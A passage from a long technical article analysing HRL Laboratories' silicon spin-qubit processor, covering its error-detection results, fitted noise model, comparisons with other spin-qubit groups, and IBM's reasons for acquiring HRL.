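The test does not cover full quantum codes, where each data qubit takes part in more gates and leakage has more ways to spread. HRL also tried removing individual resets from its error-detecting code but has not finished analysing the results. It found no sign that leakage disturbed that code while the resets were on.

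### The error-detecting code

HRL's last test used a code that detects both flips and phase errors. Its name, 4,2,2, means that four physical qubits hold two logical qubits at distance 2, which is enough to detect any single error but not to locate it. The code had already run on other kinds of hardware, including superconducting qubits in a 2017 experiment by an IBM group that included Jay Gambetta.

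The four logical states are

00 = (0000 + 1111)/√2

01 = (0011 + 1100)/√2

10 = (0101 + 1010)/√2

11 = (0110 + 1001)/√2

Each of these contains only strings with an even number of 1s. If one qubit flips, that number becomes odd, and a check on all four qubits detects the change. A phase error on one qubit instead turns the plus sign into a minus, which a second check detects by comparing the signs.

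HRL used one spare qubit to carry out both checks. An error on this qubit halfway through a check can spread to two data qubits, and two flips can go undetected because they leave the number of 1s even. To catch such errors, HRL linked the sixth qubit, called a flag, to the spare qubit around the vulnerable moment. If the flag reads 1, an error has occurred.

HRL prepared four starting states, two to test flips and two to test phase errors, and ran each 10,000 times with three rounds of checks. It kept a run only if every flag read 0, both checks gave consistent results throughout, and the final readings of the four data qubits agreed with the checks. About 77% of runs failed at least one of these conditions. Of the roughly 2,300 runs left for each starting state, 95% ended in the right logical state. When HRL ignored the checks and kept every run, 59% did.

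The improvement from 59% to 95% shows that the checks catch most of the errors. The results were similar for all four starting states, so the code detects both types of error about equally well. But HRL did not perform gates on the logical qubits, and it measured each state only in the way that matched its preparation. The 95% is therefore the chance of reading back the expected answer in those four cases, and it does not show that the processor can preserve any state of two logical qubits.

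The discard rate is high. If each of the three rounds removed the same share of runs, about 61% would survive each round and fewer than 1% would survive ten. Measurement errors explain part of this. HRL estimated the error rate at about 1.2% per measurement, and an error in any of a run's 16 measurements could spoil the run, so these errors alone would reject about 18% of runs. Most of the other rejections must come from errors during gates and while qubits wait.

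PostQuantum calls the 77% discard rate high compared with other hardware and notes that Google keeps every run in its surface code experiments. The comparison with Google is a little unfair, because a distance-2 code can only detect errors and discard the affected runs, whereas a larger surface code can correct errors. The criticism still matters for any long computation, since even an excellent error-detecting code rejects almost every run once the computation is long enough.

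### Unexplained bursts of errors

While the distance-5 code was running, three of its four checks sometimes began changing far more often than usual together. The fourth was hardly affected. These bursts ended on their own and typically lasted 164 rounds, or 14 milliseconds.

HRL suspects faults in preparing or measuring the spare qubits, because one of the two measurement sites was already unreliable. When HRL removed the runs that contained a burst, most of the errors linking several checks disappeared, but an unexplained link between two of the checks remained. In one set of 50,000 runs of two rounds each, it removed 1,490, or 3%. Because the runs were so short, the processor may have spent about 3% of its time in a burst.

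These events weaken the case for extending the 4.7-fold gain to larger codes, because the calculation assumes independent errors and a burst affects three checks for hundreds of rounds. If the cause is one bad measurement site, replacing it should solve the problem. HRL did not see bursts in the distance-3 or 4,2,2 tests, which is consistent with a local fault, but it has not found the cause.

### The fitted miscalibration term

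HRL built two simulations of the distance-3 code. The first tracked whole qubits and used their measured gate errors, while the second tracked every electron and started from the measured noise at each dot. The first predicted the logical error to within 15%, and the second was similarly close. This suggests that errors measured on one or two qubits can predict the behaviour of a small code, and that running the parts together added no much larger errors.

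With measured noise alone, however, the second simulation gave fewer gate errors than the experiment, so HRL added a term for errors in pulse strength. HRL assumed that all pulses between a given pair of dots were too strong or too weak by the same percentage during a run, and drew that percentage at random for each pair. Setting its typical size to 1.5% made the simulated CNOT errors match the measured ones. In the simulation of the distance-3 code, this term accounted for about 80% of detection events.

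HRL calls the term "ersatz", and PostQuantum calls it essentially a fudge factor. The criticism is fair about the cause of the errors, because the term stands for something HRL cannot yet calculate from the hardware's design. But HRL fitted the term to the CNOT and then tested it by predicting the results of a different experiment, the distance-3 code, and the prediction agreed with the results.

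The agreement for the 4,2,2 code is weaker evidence. The refrigerator warmed up unexpectedly before HRL had finished measuring the chip, so HRL had to assume a value for the electrical noise. It then adjusted the miscalibration to 0.9% to reproduce the detection events in that same experiment. The simulation also correctly predicted how many runs would survive, but that number depends closely on the detection events HRL had already fitted.

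The term is also inaccurate in some details. In the simulations, a badly calibrated pair of dots stays that way for the whole run and repeatedly damages the same qubit. The real processor had fewer of these linked errors, probably because its errors depend on which pulses came just before. This difference is reassuring because error-correcting codes work better against scattered errors than linked ones.

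The size of the term also suggests how accurate the gates were in the repetition codes. Minato's result for a 1% error in every pulse implies a CNOT error of about 1.2% for a mistake of 1.5%. HRL's pulse sequence is different, so this estimate is approximate, but it fits HRL's statement that the later hardware had better gates. The 0.3% average should not be read as the CNOT error in the distance-5 code.

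### When HRL decoded the results

HRL decoded the results after the runs, meaning that it used the checks to work out which errors had probably occurred. *A digitally controlled silicon quantum processing unit* does not state this timing directly, but the controller followed a stored program, so no decoded result could have changed what it did next. HRL also extracted the distance-3 results from the distance-5 data, which required a record of the runs.

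The cryogenic controller ran all the gates the error checks needed, but the step that identifies and corrects the errors took place elsewhere. HRL Laboratories' press release still calls this "the first time error correction has been executed entirely by a cryogenic controller".

Decoding errors fast enough may be easier for HRL than for groups with quicker rounds. The program that HRL used for the distance-3 code can correct a million errors per second on one processor core, according to the paper describing it. At that speed, it could correct about 85 errors during each 85-microsecond round, far more than a small code produces. HRL would lose some of this advantage if it shortened the rounds, and it would still have to send the results back to the controller in time.

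### Are the remaining problems only engineering?

HRL's researchers say the qubit's design no longer limits the processor. They attribute the remaining errors to calibration, power supply, stray magnetic fields and the quality of the signals inside the system, and expect all of these problems to have "highly feasible engineering solutions". If the CNOT error fell from 0.3% to the 0.02% that the chip's own noise would cause, and every other operation were as accurate, each logical qubit would need about 160 physical qubits instead of 1,900, according to the surface code's rule of thumb.

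The measurements on the separate chip are the best evidence for HRL's view. The later hardware also supports it, because HRL improved the gates by changing the equipment around the qubits while keeping the basic design. PostQuantum, otherwise one of the more critical commentators, finds it encouraging that the qubits are more advanced than the system that controls them.

HRL concluded that most of the observed error probably starts inside the controller, but it inferred this by elimination and has not traced the error to a particular circuit. It simulated how pulses travel through the cable and circuit boards, leaving out the controller. With 20 nanoseconds between pulses, as in HRL's multi-qubit tests, the simulated distortion caused almost ten times less error than noise in the chip. HRL cannot simply send pulses faster, because with 8 nanoseconds between them, the simulated distortion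 caused almost five times more error than the chip's noise.

If HRL's conclusion is correct, the controller that solves much of the wiring problem is also the main source of error. HRL would have to make its pulses more accurate while using far less power per qubit. Neither goal seems to require new physics, but they may conflict, because accurate, low-noise analogue circuits tend to use more power.

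Natalia Ares, a physicist at the University of Oxford, wrote a commentary that *Nature* published with the paper. According to *Nature*'s press release, Ares described the challenge of building practical quantum computers as "one of engineering as well as physics" and thought practical machines were approaching quickly. But Ares wrote that it remains to be seen whether silicon quantum processors will advance as ordinary chips did. NCCR SPIN, which has reason to welcome the result, cautions that no single experiment will decide which kind of qubit succeeds.

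HRL's evidence that only engineering problems remain comes from experiments with at most seven qubits. Effects too rare or too weak to matter at that size could still limit a processor with thousands of qubits. HRL could learn much about this from its existing chip by using all 18 qubits at once and checking whether the gates stay as accurate and the bursts remain absent.

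## How other spin-qubit groups compare

HRL has the most accurate exchange-only qubits, but most spin-qubit groups use other designs, and several do better than HRL on at least one measure. Silicon Quantum Computing in Sydney has reported a more accurate two-qubit gate, Groove Quantum in the Netherlands has operated more qubits together, and a group in Shenzhen has performed gates on logical qubits. None of them has reported hundreds of rounds of error checks run by a controller inside the refrigerator. IBM therefore bought the most complete system, but it is not yet clear which design is best.

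Most of HRL's rivals store each qubit in a single spin, as Loss and DiVincenzo proposed in 1998, and rotate it with microwaves. For two-qubit gates they use the exchange interaction, as HRL does, but with a different effect. The two spins have different microwave frequencies, and if the difference is much larger than the exchange strength J/h, they cannot swap. Exchange instead lowers the energy of ↑↓ and ↓↑, so a phase builds up that depends on both spins. After a time

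t = 1 / (2J/h)

and small corrections to each qubit, the result is a controlled-Z or CZ gate, which changes the sign of the 11 state and leaves the other three alone. Single-qubit gates before and after a CZ turn it into a CNOT. At a J/h of 10 megahertz, the CZ takes at least 50 nanoseconds. One smooth exchange pulse can therefore do the work of HRL's 37.

### Delft's moving electron

A group at QuTech in Delft published its latest result in the same issue of *Nature* as HRL's. *Weight-four parity checks with silicon spin qubits* (Undseth, Meggiato and colleagues, 2026) describes a silicon chip with four fixed electrons beside a narrow channel. A fifth electron, the spare qubit, travels along the channel and visits each of the four in turn, as most of the surface code's checks require.

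The spare electron starts next to a sensor at one end of the channel. Voltages on the electrodes along the channel rise and fall in sequence, creating a moving dip that carries the electron at 1.8 metres per second. The dip pauses beside each fixed electron while an exchange pulse adds a phase that depends on whether that electron is 0 or 1. The group then flips all the qubits with microwaves and sends the spare on a second trip, which cancels most of the unwanted phases. Measuring the spare shows whether the four data qubits contain an even or odd number of 1s.

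A round trip to the furthest electron covers about 1.2 micrometres and takes 0.73 microseconds. After the group corrected for errors in preparing and reading the data qubits, the four-way check for flips worked 72% of the time and the one for phase errors 67%. A check counted as working only if the spare qubit gave the right result and all four data qubits stayed in their intended states. Random results would pass only about 3% of the time, but error correction needs far better checks than these. Most of the error comes from the exchange pulses, each of which has an error of 5% to 10%. The group repeated a simpler two-way check 35 times in a row, but it has not yet run a full code.

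HRL has also run four-way checks, in its error-detecting code. The advantage of Delft's design is how it connects distant qubits. HRL's qubits interact only with their neighbours in the grid, so bringing together two qubits four places apart and returning them takes six swaps of 15 pulses each. At the 2026 processor's error per pulse, that would add about 0.7% error. In Delft's design, a round trip to the nearest stop adds 2.1% and one to the furthest adds 2.3%, because much of the error arises as the electron enters and leaves the channel. Shuttling is less accurate than HRL's swaps over short distances today, but it should be more accurate over long ones. This matters most for codes that use fewer physical qubits than the surface code, because they need long connections.

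Wider spacing also reduces unwanted coupling and leaves room for wires and sensors. The Delft group could not detect any exchange between idle data qubits. It expects that a single sensor could set up about 100 qubits, whereas HRL's chip has six sensors for 54 dots. But each measurement takes about 10 microseconds, so reading 100 qubits one at a time would take about a millisecond. A large machine would need more channels and sensors to avoid that delay.

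### Qubits from industrial production lines

Diraq, an Australian company with roots at the University of New South Wales, works with imec, a Belgian research centre that makes Diraq's chips on 300-millimetre wafers, the size used in the most advanced chip factories. Diraq's electrons sit directly beneath an oxide layer, as in an ordinary transistor, while HRL's sit in a buried layer of silicon. *A 300 mm foundry silicon spin qubit unit cell exceeding 99 %* (2024) reports errors below 1% for every basic operation on two qubits, including the two-qubit gate. The result was important for manufacturing because earlier silicon qubits with such accurate two-qubit gates had come from custom fabrication.

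*Eight-Qubit Operation of a 300 mm SiMOS Foundry-Fabricated Device* (Nickl, Dumoulin Stuyck and colleagues, 2025) describes a row of eight qubits made with the same process and operated as four pairs. All eight responded to microwaves, and the best kept its phase for 1.31 milliseconds using a pulse that cancels slow noise. Two-qubit control was much less successful. The researchers could switch exchange on smoothly in only one pair, after loading nine electrons into one dot and three into the other, and they did not report that gate's error. They attribute the problem to the size and spacing of the electrodes.

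imec said the result shows that industrial manufacturing can support silicon processors with more than two qubits. The experiment supports this for making and controlling individual qubits, but a useful processor also needs working gates between all the neighbours. *Nature Communications* published the paper in July 2026, according to PostQuantum's *Diraq Eight-Qubit Foundry Silicon Array* (2026). In separate work with ETH Zurich, imec made a silicon spin qubit that kept its phase for 4 milliseconds, NCCR SPIN reported.

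Intel is HRL's closest rival in design, because it also makes exchange-only qubits. *Short two-qubit pulse sequences for exchange-only spin qubits in 2D layouts* (2024) describes two such qubits on Tunnel Falls, Intel's chip with 12 quantum dots in a row. The researchers added a library of pulse sequences to Intel's compiler, which picks a sequence to suit the connections between the dots. They tested the two-qubit gates by checking that different inputs gave the expected outputs. *From NISQ to Fault-Tolerance* (2026) cites Intel's 2025 *Nature* paper, *Operating two exchange-only qubits in parallel*.

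Intel has also tried pulsing both pairs of neighbouring electrons in a qubit at once. *Fast quantum gates for exchange-only qubits using simultaneous exchange pulses* (2024) explains that this rotates the qubit about axes that separate pulses cannot reach, so some gates take less time. HRL is therefore not the only group working on this design, but it has run larger tests than Intel's two-qubit experiments, and *A digitally controlled silicon quantum processing unit* describes HRL's gates as about ten times more accurate than earlier exchange-only ones.

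Intel's production line also makes single-spin qubits. RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, compared some of them with qubits from its own laboratory in an October 2026 preprint, *Control-Noise Trade-offs in Industrially Integrated 28Si/SiGe Spin-1/2 Qubits* (Camenzind, Jin and colleagues, 2026). Quarter-turns of the Intel-made qubits had measured errors of about 0.01%. Both types of chip rely on tiny cobalt magnets, which let microwaves rotate the spins.

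Intel placed the magnets further from the electrons, among the chip's wiring. The magnetic field therefore varied less around the electrons, which made the qubits less sensitive to electrical noise. With noise cancellation, they kept their phase for about 200 microseconds, compared with 70 for RIKEN's own qubits. But the Intel chips needed about six times as much microwave power to rotate the qubits at the same speed. RIKEN's group was among the first to make an accurate two-qubit gate in silicon. *Fast universal quantum gate above the fault-tolerance threshold in silicon* (Noiri, Takeda and colleagues, 2022) reported a gate error below 1%, the approximate threshold for error correction with the surface code.

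### Atoms placed in silicon

Silicon Quantum Computing builds qubits from phosphorus atoms, whose nuclei act as tiny magnets with two spin states. The company uses the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to mark where each atom should go. *An 11-qubit atom processor in silicon* (Edlbauer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two clusters 13 nanometres apart, one of four atoms and one of five. The atoms in each cluster share one electron, so the processor has nine nuclear qubits and two electron qubits.

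The electron's microwave frequency depends on the direction of every nuclear spin in its cluster, so a pulse at one frequency can rotate the electron through a full circle only when the nuclei are in one particular arrangement. The full turn returns the electron to where it started but flips the sign of that arrangement's amplitude. This acts as a CZ gate on the nuclei, with an error of 0.10%. A gate between the two electrons had an error of 0.36%. The group also entangled eight nuclei across both clusters.

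Nuclei are well shielded from their surroundings, and some kept their phase for more than half a second with noise cancellation. But every extra nucleus doubles the number of electron frequencies in its cluster. The two clusters have 16 and 32, and the coupling between them doubles the total to 96. The group found that the frequencies in a cluster drift together, so it can update all 96 with two measurements. Clusters cannot grow very large before their frequencies crowd together, so a bigger processor will depend on the links between clusters. Entangled pairs were a 91% to 99.5% match for the ideal state within a cluster, but only 87% to 97% between clusters.

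The Shenzhen International Quantum Academy uses the same kind of qubit. Zhang, Li and colleagues detected both bit-flip and phase errors with four phosphorus nuclei in *Demonstration of quantum error detection in a silicon quantum processor* (2025), although their code held no logical qubit. The average CZ error was 2.2%. At the reported rate, flipping a nucleus takes about 50 microseconds, more than half the time HRL's processor needs for a full round of error checks.

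The group then used the 4,2,2 code, which HRL also ran, to encode two logical qubits. Its conference abstract, *Universal logical operations in a silicon quantum processor*, reports a universal set of logical gates, which is enough to build any computation. Quantum Computing Report's *Universal Logical Operations Implemented in Silicon Donor Quantum Processor* describes this as a first for silicon spin qubits. The group also used the logical qubits for a small chemistry calculation, according to The Quantum Insider's *Chinese Researchers Demonstrate Logical Operations on Silicon Quantum Processor* (2026). HRL performed no logical gates, so the Shenzhen group is ahead on that step, although unwanted interactions between its qubits remain a problem.

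### Eighteen qubits in germanium

Groove Quantum, a company in Delft, makes its qubits from holes in germanium instead of electrons in silicon. A hole is a missing electron that behaves like a positive charge. Its spin responds strongly to electric fields, so Groove can rotate the spin without a micromagnet by applying microwaves to the electrodes that form the dot.

*Simultaneous operation of an 18-qubit modular array in germanium* (Dijkema, Zhang and colleagues, preprint, April 2026) describes a grid of two rows of nine qubits. The grid consists of three identical blocks, each with its own sensor. The researchers can prepare and read the blocks at the same time, so adding more blocks should not lengthen these steps. The average single-qubit gate error was 0.2%. In one test, the group rotated nine of the qubits at once, and the results were almost as clear as when it rotated them individually.

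Groove's germanium array was the largest spin-qubit array anyone had operated when the preprint appeared. HRL's chip has room for the same number of qubits, but its largest error-correction test used seven. Groove's two-qubit results are more limited. The group made CZ gates on two pairs and entangled three qubits, but the main text gives no error for those gates. The array is good evidence that germanium qubits can be added without losing single-qubit accuracy, but it is not yet good evidence that they can run a long computation.

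### Why the error figures are hard to compare

| Group | Qubits operated together | Two-qubit error | Code run | Control method | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRL | 7 | 0.3% average | Distance-5 repetition; 4,2,2 | Voltage pulses | HRL's 200 mm process |
| Delft | 5 | 5–10%, exchange only | None; separate four-way checks | Microwaves, micromagnet and shuttling | Research device |
| Diraq and imec | 8, in pairs | Below 1% on a two-qubit chip | None | Microwaves from an antenna | imec's 300 mm line |
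| Intel | 2 | Input-output tests in 2024 | None | Voltage pulses | Intel's 300 mm line |
| RIKEN | Chips of 3 qubits | Below 1% on a 2022 chip | None in the 2026 study | Microwaves and micromagnet | Intel's 300 mm line |
| Silicon Quantum Computing | 11 | 0.10% nuclei; 0.36% electrons | None | Microwave and radio pulses | Atoms placed by microscope |
| Shenzhen | 4 nuclei and 1 electron | 2.2% average in 2025 | 4,2,2 with logical gates | Microwave and radio pulses | Atoms placed by microscope |
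| Groove Quantum | 18 | No figure | None | Microwaves on the electrodes | Germanium research device |

The figures in the error column are not directly comparable, partly because "error" can refer to very different operations. *Benchmarking exchange-only control of a 48-spin singlet manifold* (2026) reports tests on a 54-dot chip with a 4-kelvin controller, the same layout as HRL's processor. The error was 0.032% per exchange pulse, which the paper compares favourably with errors above 0.1% per two-qubit gate on other hardware. The comparison is reasonable for that experiment, which used 48 electrons as one large system, not divided into qubits. But a CNOT between exchange-only qubits takes 37 pulses, so errors of 0.032% per pulse would add up to about 1.2%.

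Single-qubit error rates are also hard to compare directly. RIKEN's 0.01% is for a quarter-turn, while HRL's 0.02% is for a complete gate made of four pulses. Part of HRL's error is leakage, in which the qubit leaves its two valid states, and this does more harm than an ordinary error of the same size. A single electron spin can't leak this way because it has only two states, both valid.

The groups also measure errors differently. HRL and Silicon Quantum Computing use randomized benchmarking, which mainly gives an average. Diraq used gate set tomography, which runs many chosen sequences and fits a detailed model of every operation, and can separate constant errors from random ones. Delft's 5% to 10% is the error left after the researchers subtracted the error from shuttling, and the whole operation had an error of 11% to 17%.

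Some groups report an average error, and others report the error for a selected pair. Silicon Quantum Computing's 0.10% comes from one pair of nuclei, so it is arguably closer to HRL's lowest reproducible error of 0.09% than to HRL's average as a basis for comparison. Diraq's figure comes from a two-qubit chip, which has no other qubits to disturb the gate. A fairer test would have each group run the same error-correcting code for many rounds, because the result would include errors from measurement, waiting and leakage.

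### One electron or three

One argument for single-spin qubits is that they take up less space. HRL's 54 dots hold 18 exchange-only qubits but could in principle hold 54 single-spin qubits. A surface-code logical qubit made of 449 physical qubits would need 449 dots with single spins and 1,347 with HRL's encoding, not counting any extra electrons for leakage resets.

Single-spin gates also need fewer pulses, so each pulse can be less accurate. To reach a two-qubit error of 0.3%, a gate with one exchange pulse can tolerate an error of nearly 0.3% in that pulse, while HRL's 37-pulse gate can tolerate an average error of only about 0.008% per pulse. Single spins don't need leakage resets either.

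The main argument for exchange-only qubits is that they avoid microwaves, which become harder to manage as the number of qubits grows. Nickl and colleagues kept their microwave power low because heating seemed to shift the qubits' frequencies. A flip took 2.4 to 3.5 microseconds, partly because of the low power and partly because the antenna was far from the dots. HRL's entire CNOT takes about 0.9 microseconds. Other single-spin devices are faster than Nickl's. A quarter-turn takes 0.25 microseconds in Delft's, but HRL can perform any single-qubit gate in about 0.08 microseconds.

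Undseth and colleagues drove all their qubits through one electrode and relied on each qubit having a different frequency. They still had to measure and correct the phase shifts that pulses on one qubit caused in the others. Their pulses were about 10 megahertz wide and their signal generator covered 400 megahertz, so it could address at most about 40 qubits. Engineers could add generators or reuse frequencies in distant parts of a chip, but either would complicate the control system.

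Exchange can also cause problems when it is supposed to be off. *Highly Tunable Two-Qubit Interactions in Si/SiGe Quantum Dots by Interchanging the Roles* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2025) explains that any remaining coupling must be much weaker than the microwave rotation, or one qubit's gate will depend on its neighbour's state. Slow rotations make this requirement stricter. The group made exchange easier to switch by swapping the roles of two sets of electrodes, so better chip design can reduce the problem.

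The objection to magnets is weaker because it applies to only some single-spin designs. Diraq instead uses small natural differences between its electrons, and Groove's hole qubits need no magnet.

HRL's working controller is its best evidence for the exchange-only design, but it is not conclusive because cold control is also possible with single-spin qubits. According to Diraq's *All papers* page, a University of Sydney control chip that runs even colder than HRL's has operated single-spin qubits made by Diraq, though it has not run repeated error checks.

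The choice may therefore depend on whether extra dots and very accurate pulses add less difficulty as the machine grows than microwave signals for every qubit. Intel's chips have hosted both kinds of qubit, so IBM could probably use much of HRL's work on materials and dots even if it later switched to single spins. IBM would have to add a way to deliver microwaves and redesign the controller, which is the part of HRL's system that benefits most from using three electrons.

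## Why IBM wants a second kind of qubit

IBM's published plan for quantum computers runs to the mid-2030s and uses only superconducting qubits. IBM bought HRL for what might come after that, and its main argument for spin qubits is that they are much smaller. HRL's quantum dots are millions of times smaller than a superconducting qubit, but their wiring and error correction currently more than cancel that advantage.

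### IBM's superconducting plan

IBM introduced its current processor, Nighthawk r2, in September 2026. It has 120 qubits, can run more than 7,500 operations with useful accuracy, and produces up to 100,000 samples per second. A sample is the result of one run of a program, and some applications need millions or billions of them. *IBM's Quantum Nighthawk adds speed and quality* (Gibson, 2026) reports that r2 repeated a simulation of a material eight times faster than IBM's Heron processor had run it, partly because r2 resets its qubits faster between runs.

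On 11 November IBM (2026) announced the next version, r3, which will have 520 qubits and run 10,000 operations. If every operation is a two-qubit gate and all the qubits are busy, r3 can run only about 38 gates in a row on each qubit, compared with about 125 on r2, so such programs will have to be shorter on r3 despite the extra qubits.

In 2027 IBM plans to link two r3 processors into a computer with 1,040 qubits. *IBM to offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes an Ars Technica article that says IBM had previously intended to link nine Nighthawks. Nine 120-qubit chips would have had 1,080 qubits, so the total has barely changed, but IBM now depends more on larger chips and less on the links between them. In this year's tests, those links transferred a qubit's state with 99.3% accuracy. The 0.7% error is more than twice the average error of HRL's CNOT,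 and IBM wants to reduce it to 0.1%.

| Machine | Date | Qubits | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nighthawk r2 | September 2026 | 120 physical | 7,500 |
| Nighthawk r3 | Announced November 2026 | 520 physical | 10,000 |
| Starling | By 2029 | 200 logical | 100 million |
| Blue Jay | Mid-2030s | 2,000 logical | 1 billion |

Starling will run 10,000 times as many operations as r3, which is possible only with error correction. It will use roughly 10,000 physical qubits, according to Live Science's *IBM will build monster 10,000-qubit quantum computer by 2029*, or about 50 for each logical qubit. Before Starling, IBM plans to build a processor called Kookaburra to test a single Starling module with its own memory and logical processing unit. IBM (2025) plans 2,000 logical qubits for Blue Jay, which would need about 100,000 physical qubits at Starling's ratio.

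IBM's date for Blue Jay has become vaguer, but the machine may not be late. Live Science gave the date as 2033 after IBM set out the plan in June 2025. A few weeks later, Gill (2025) wrote in *IBM Plans To Build ‘Starling’ Quantum Computer By 2029* that it would come sometime after 2033. IBM said "mid-2030s" when it announced the HRL deal, but Quartz still gave 2033 in its report of an interview held the day before.

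On 28 May 2026, IBM said it would invest more than $10 billion in quantum computing over five years (Reuters, *IBM to Invest $10 Billion for Large-Scale Quantum Computer by 2029*, 2026). A week earlier, the US government had decided to take stakes totaling $2 billion in nine quantum computing companies. Half of that money is for IBM to set up Anderon, a chip manufacturer.

In October IBM (2026) announced that it had reached Stage C of DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative. DARPA started the programme in 2024 to find out whether, by 2033, anyone can build a fault-tolerant computer whose results are worth more than the machine costs. Companies submitted a concept in Stage A and a detailed research plan, including its risks, in Stage B. In Stage C, independent experts test the hardware. Gambetta said the selection "validates the strength of IBM's path", but so far DARPA has accepted IBM's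 plans, not its hardware. If Blue Jay arrives after 2033, IBM will have to show that Starling meets DARPA's goal.

IBM held its developer conference in Chicago in the week it announced r3. *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry* (Vellante, 2026) reports that Gambetta set a new target there of showing an impact on industry by 2028. Starling is not due until 2029 and spin qubits will not be ready in time, so IBM would have to meet the target with Nighthawk processors and better software.

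### IBM's reasons for buying HRL

In its July announcement, IBM said HRL's knowledge of spin qubits could offer "new insights into how to best scale quantum computers" in the next decade. In its explainer, IBM adds that spin qubits keep their information for a long time, have low error rates and are fairly easy to control. IBM expects them to run large programs "with low overhead" once the technology matures. HRL's current processor is far from this, since each qubit requires three electrons and each CNOT requires 37 pulses.

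Gambetta was more specific in an interview with Reuters the day before the announcement. According to Quartz, he said the smaller size of spin qubits will start to matter to IBM once Blue Jay arrives. PostQuantum puts "start to matter" in quotation marks, but Quartz does not, so the wording may be a journalist's. Gambetta also said the future would be spins, superconducting circuits "or possibly a combination of them", and that he would not have pursued a second path unless it could be integrated with the first.

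IBM can make both superconducting qubits and HRL's spin qubits on silicon wafers with similar tools. HRL's qubits are also easier than most spin qubits to put in a refrigerator beside IBM's superconducting circuits. Most single-spin qubits need a strong magnetic field, which disturbs those circuits. HRL's three-electron qubits need no magnetic field, and HRL ran its processor at close to zero field by using coils outside the refrigerator to cancel the Earth's field.

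Putting both kinds of qubit on the same chip would be harder. *A digitally controlled silicon quantum processing unit* lists superconducting metal near the dots as one cause of error, because the metal distorts the magnetic field and can trap small amounts of it. A combined computer would also need a way to transfer a state from one kind of qubit to the other, which HRL's processor does not have.

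HRL is not IBM's only source of spin qubits. Gambetta told Reuters that IBM had "a parallel path" of spin technology that it would make available very soon. He may have meant the work of IBM's laboratory near Zurich, which has studied spin qubits for years. In 2022 researchers there and at the University of Basel reported a qubit that worked above 4 kelvin. They stored it in the spin of a hole inside a fin-shaped transistor, similar to those in advanced computer chips. They tested only single-qubit control, so their device was much less complete than HRL's processor, but it worked at a far higher temperature.

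### How much smaller a spin qubit is

Superconducting qubits typically sit about a millimetre apart, so each takes up about 1 square millimetre. The circuit itself is smaller, but it needs space around it for readout and for the couplers that switch its interactions with its neighbours on and off. IBM's r3, for example, will have 2,034 physical qubits, of which programmers can use 520, so each usable qubit comes with about three other circuits. These numbers fit a grid of 20 by 26 qubits with a coupler on each of its 994 links and one extra circuit per qubit, perhaps for the fast resets, although IBM has not published this breakdown.

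The smallest repeating features on HRL's qubit chip are 70 nanometres apart. If that is the distance between the electrode over a dot and the barrier electrode next to it, neighbouring dots are 140 nanometres apart. Three dots would then cover about 0.06 square micrometres, and a superconducting qubit takes up about 17 million times that area.

Theorists have proposed even denser chips. *Network architecture for a topological quantum computer in silicon* (2018) cites an estimate of 10 billion silicon qubits per square centimetre, or one in every 100-nanometre square. Error correction reduces this to on the order of a million logical qubits per square centimetre for a simple code, and about 10,000 when codes are nested inside one another, according to *Quantum information density scaling and qubit operation time constraints* (2017). A superconducting chip with 50 physical qubits per logical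 qubit would fit about two logical qubits per square centimetre.

HRL's actual chip is much less dense, because its 54 dots need room around them for six shared sensors, reservoirs that supply electrons, and electrodes that keep unused areas empty. Even if these parts made each qubit ten times larger than its three dots, the qubit would still take up less than a millionth of a square millimetre, so they do little to weaken the size argument.

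The connections to the outside matter far more. HRL's chip has 188 lines, according to PostQuantum, or about ten per qubit. Each line must connect to the package through a metal bump. If the bumps are 100 micrometres apart, a common spacing, they take up 1.9 square millimetres in total, or about 0.1 square millimetres per qubit. That is only a tenth of the area of a superconducting qubit, and a spacing of 50 micrometres would reduce it to about a fortieth. Superconducting qubits also need bumps, but these fit within the area each qubit already occupies.

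The comparison changes again with error correction, because IBM's codes need fewer physical qubits than the surface code, which suits a chip like HRL's.

| Design | Area per physical qubit (mm²) | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Area per logical qubit (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting, IBM's codes | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| HRL's connections, 0.3% error | 0.1 | 1,900 | about 200 |
| HRL's connections, 0.1% error | 0.1 | 449 | 47 |
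| HRL's dots and sensors only, 0.3% error | 0.0000006 | 1,900 | 0.001 |

The areas are rough estimates and the codes are not exactly equally reliable, but the differences in area are large enough to draw conclusions from. With today's connections and error rate, a spin-qubit computer would need about four times as much chip area as a superconducting one. If the connections took up no space, it would need tens of thousands of times less. HRL therefore can't use its size advantage until many electrodes can share each connection. If every bump served 100 electrodes through switches on the chip, a logical qubit would take about 2 square millimetres at HRL's present error rate, one twenty-fifth of the area for a superconducting one.

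HRL's controller also takes up about 22 square millimetres of silicon per qubit. IBM's control electronics are larger, but most sit at room temperature, where space is less limited. A newer manufacturing process would shrink the controller's digital circuits considerably, but the voltage converters and other analogue parts would probably shrink less.

### When size would start to matter

Blue Jay's 100,000 physical qubits would cover about 1,000 square centimetres at 1 square millimetre each. That is about one and a half of the 300-millimetre wafers that modern chip factories use, or 190 chips with as many qubits as r3. That is a lot of hardware to cool and connect, but IBM has designed its new linked refrigerators for hundreds of chips. Blue Jay therefore looks possible without spin qubits, though the extra connections in IBM's codes could make each chip larger.

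A machine ten times bigger would need a square metre of chips, split into about 1,900 linked pieces. At that size, a smaller qubit could save a great deal of refrigeration and assembly. *Is all-electrical silicon quantum computing feasible in the long term?* (2020) suggests that the size of superconducting and trapped-ion qubits becomes a concern above hundreds of thousands of qubits. Quantum Computing Report's *IBM to Acquire HRL Laboratories to Expand Quantum Roadmap* describes HRL as an additional track for systems with millions of qubits. Gambetta's remark about Blue Jay makes most sense as a statement about later machines.

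IBM's progress in error correction has delayed this point, because better codes need fewer physical qubits and so let IBM keep using large ones for longer. With the surface code, at 449 physical qubits per logical qubit, Blue Jay would need about 900,000 physical qubits and nearly 13 wafers' worth of chips.

### Speed, error and control

Superconducting qubits are much faster than HRL's. Superconducting two-qubit gates typically take less than 0.1 microseconds, and Google's superconducting processors complete a round of surface-code checks in about 1 microsecond. A round of HRL's repetition code, a simpler task, took 85 microseconds. At 100,000 samples per second, IBM's Nighthawk r2 finishes each complete run in 10 microseconds, about the time HRL's qubits need for 11 CNOTs in a row.

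| Property | Superconducting qubits | HRL's spin qubits |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between neighbours | About 1 millimetre | About 0.14 micrometres between dots |
| Two-qubit gate | Typically under 0.1 microseconds | 0.9 microseconds |
| Round of error checks | About 1 microsecond (Google, surface code) | 85 microseconds (repetition code) |
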